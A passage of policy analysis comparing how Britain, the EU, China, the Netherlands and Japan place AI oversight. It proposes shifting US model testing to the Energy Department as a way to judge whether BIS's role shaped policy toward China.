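Other governments put AI oversight in different places. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry and tests models by agreement with their developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in Europe, whether American, Chinese or European. Both approaches look more like safety policies than BIS's rules do. But neither Britain nor the European Union has a company like Nvidia, so they have little opportunity to build their policies around withholding the world's best AI chips.

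In China, too, it is hard to tell whether the agency in charge shaped AI policy. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, reviews public AI services before release and had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The reviews cover political content as well as security, which is consistent with the agency's role as internet censor. This may reflect the agency's influence, or China's leaders may have chosen the agency because they wanted control over content.

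The Netherlands and Japan would make better comparisons, because both control equipment that advanced chip factories need. A researcher could check whether their AI agencies treat Chinese models differently from American ones, and whether this changed after the two governments joined the chip controls in 2023. The comparison would still be imperfect, because neither country is competing with China for global leadership.

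The best comparison would change the agency but keep the government the same. Congress could make this possible by giving the Energy Department the mandatory testing program that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed. If the department, under a president who still wanted to beat China, required the same tests of every model offered in the United States and acted on the results regardless of who built it, that would suggest the choice of BIS had mattered. If the department also began to sort models by their developers' nationality, BIS would look much more like a tool of the rivalry than a cause of it.
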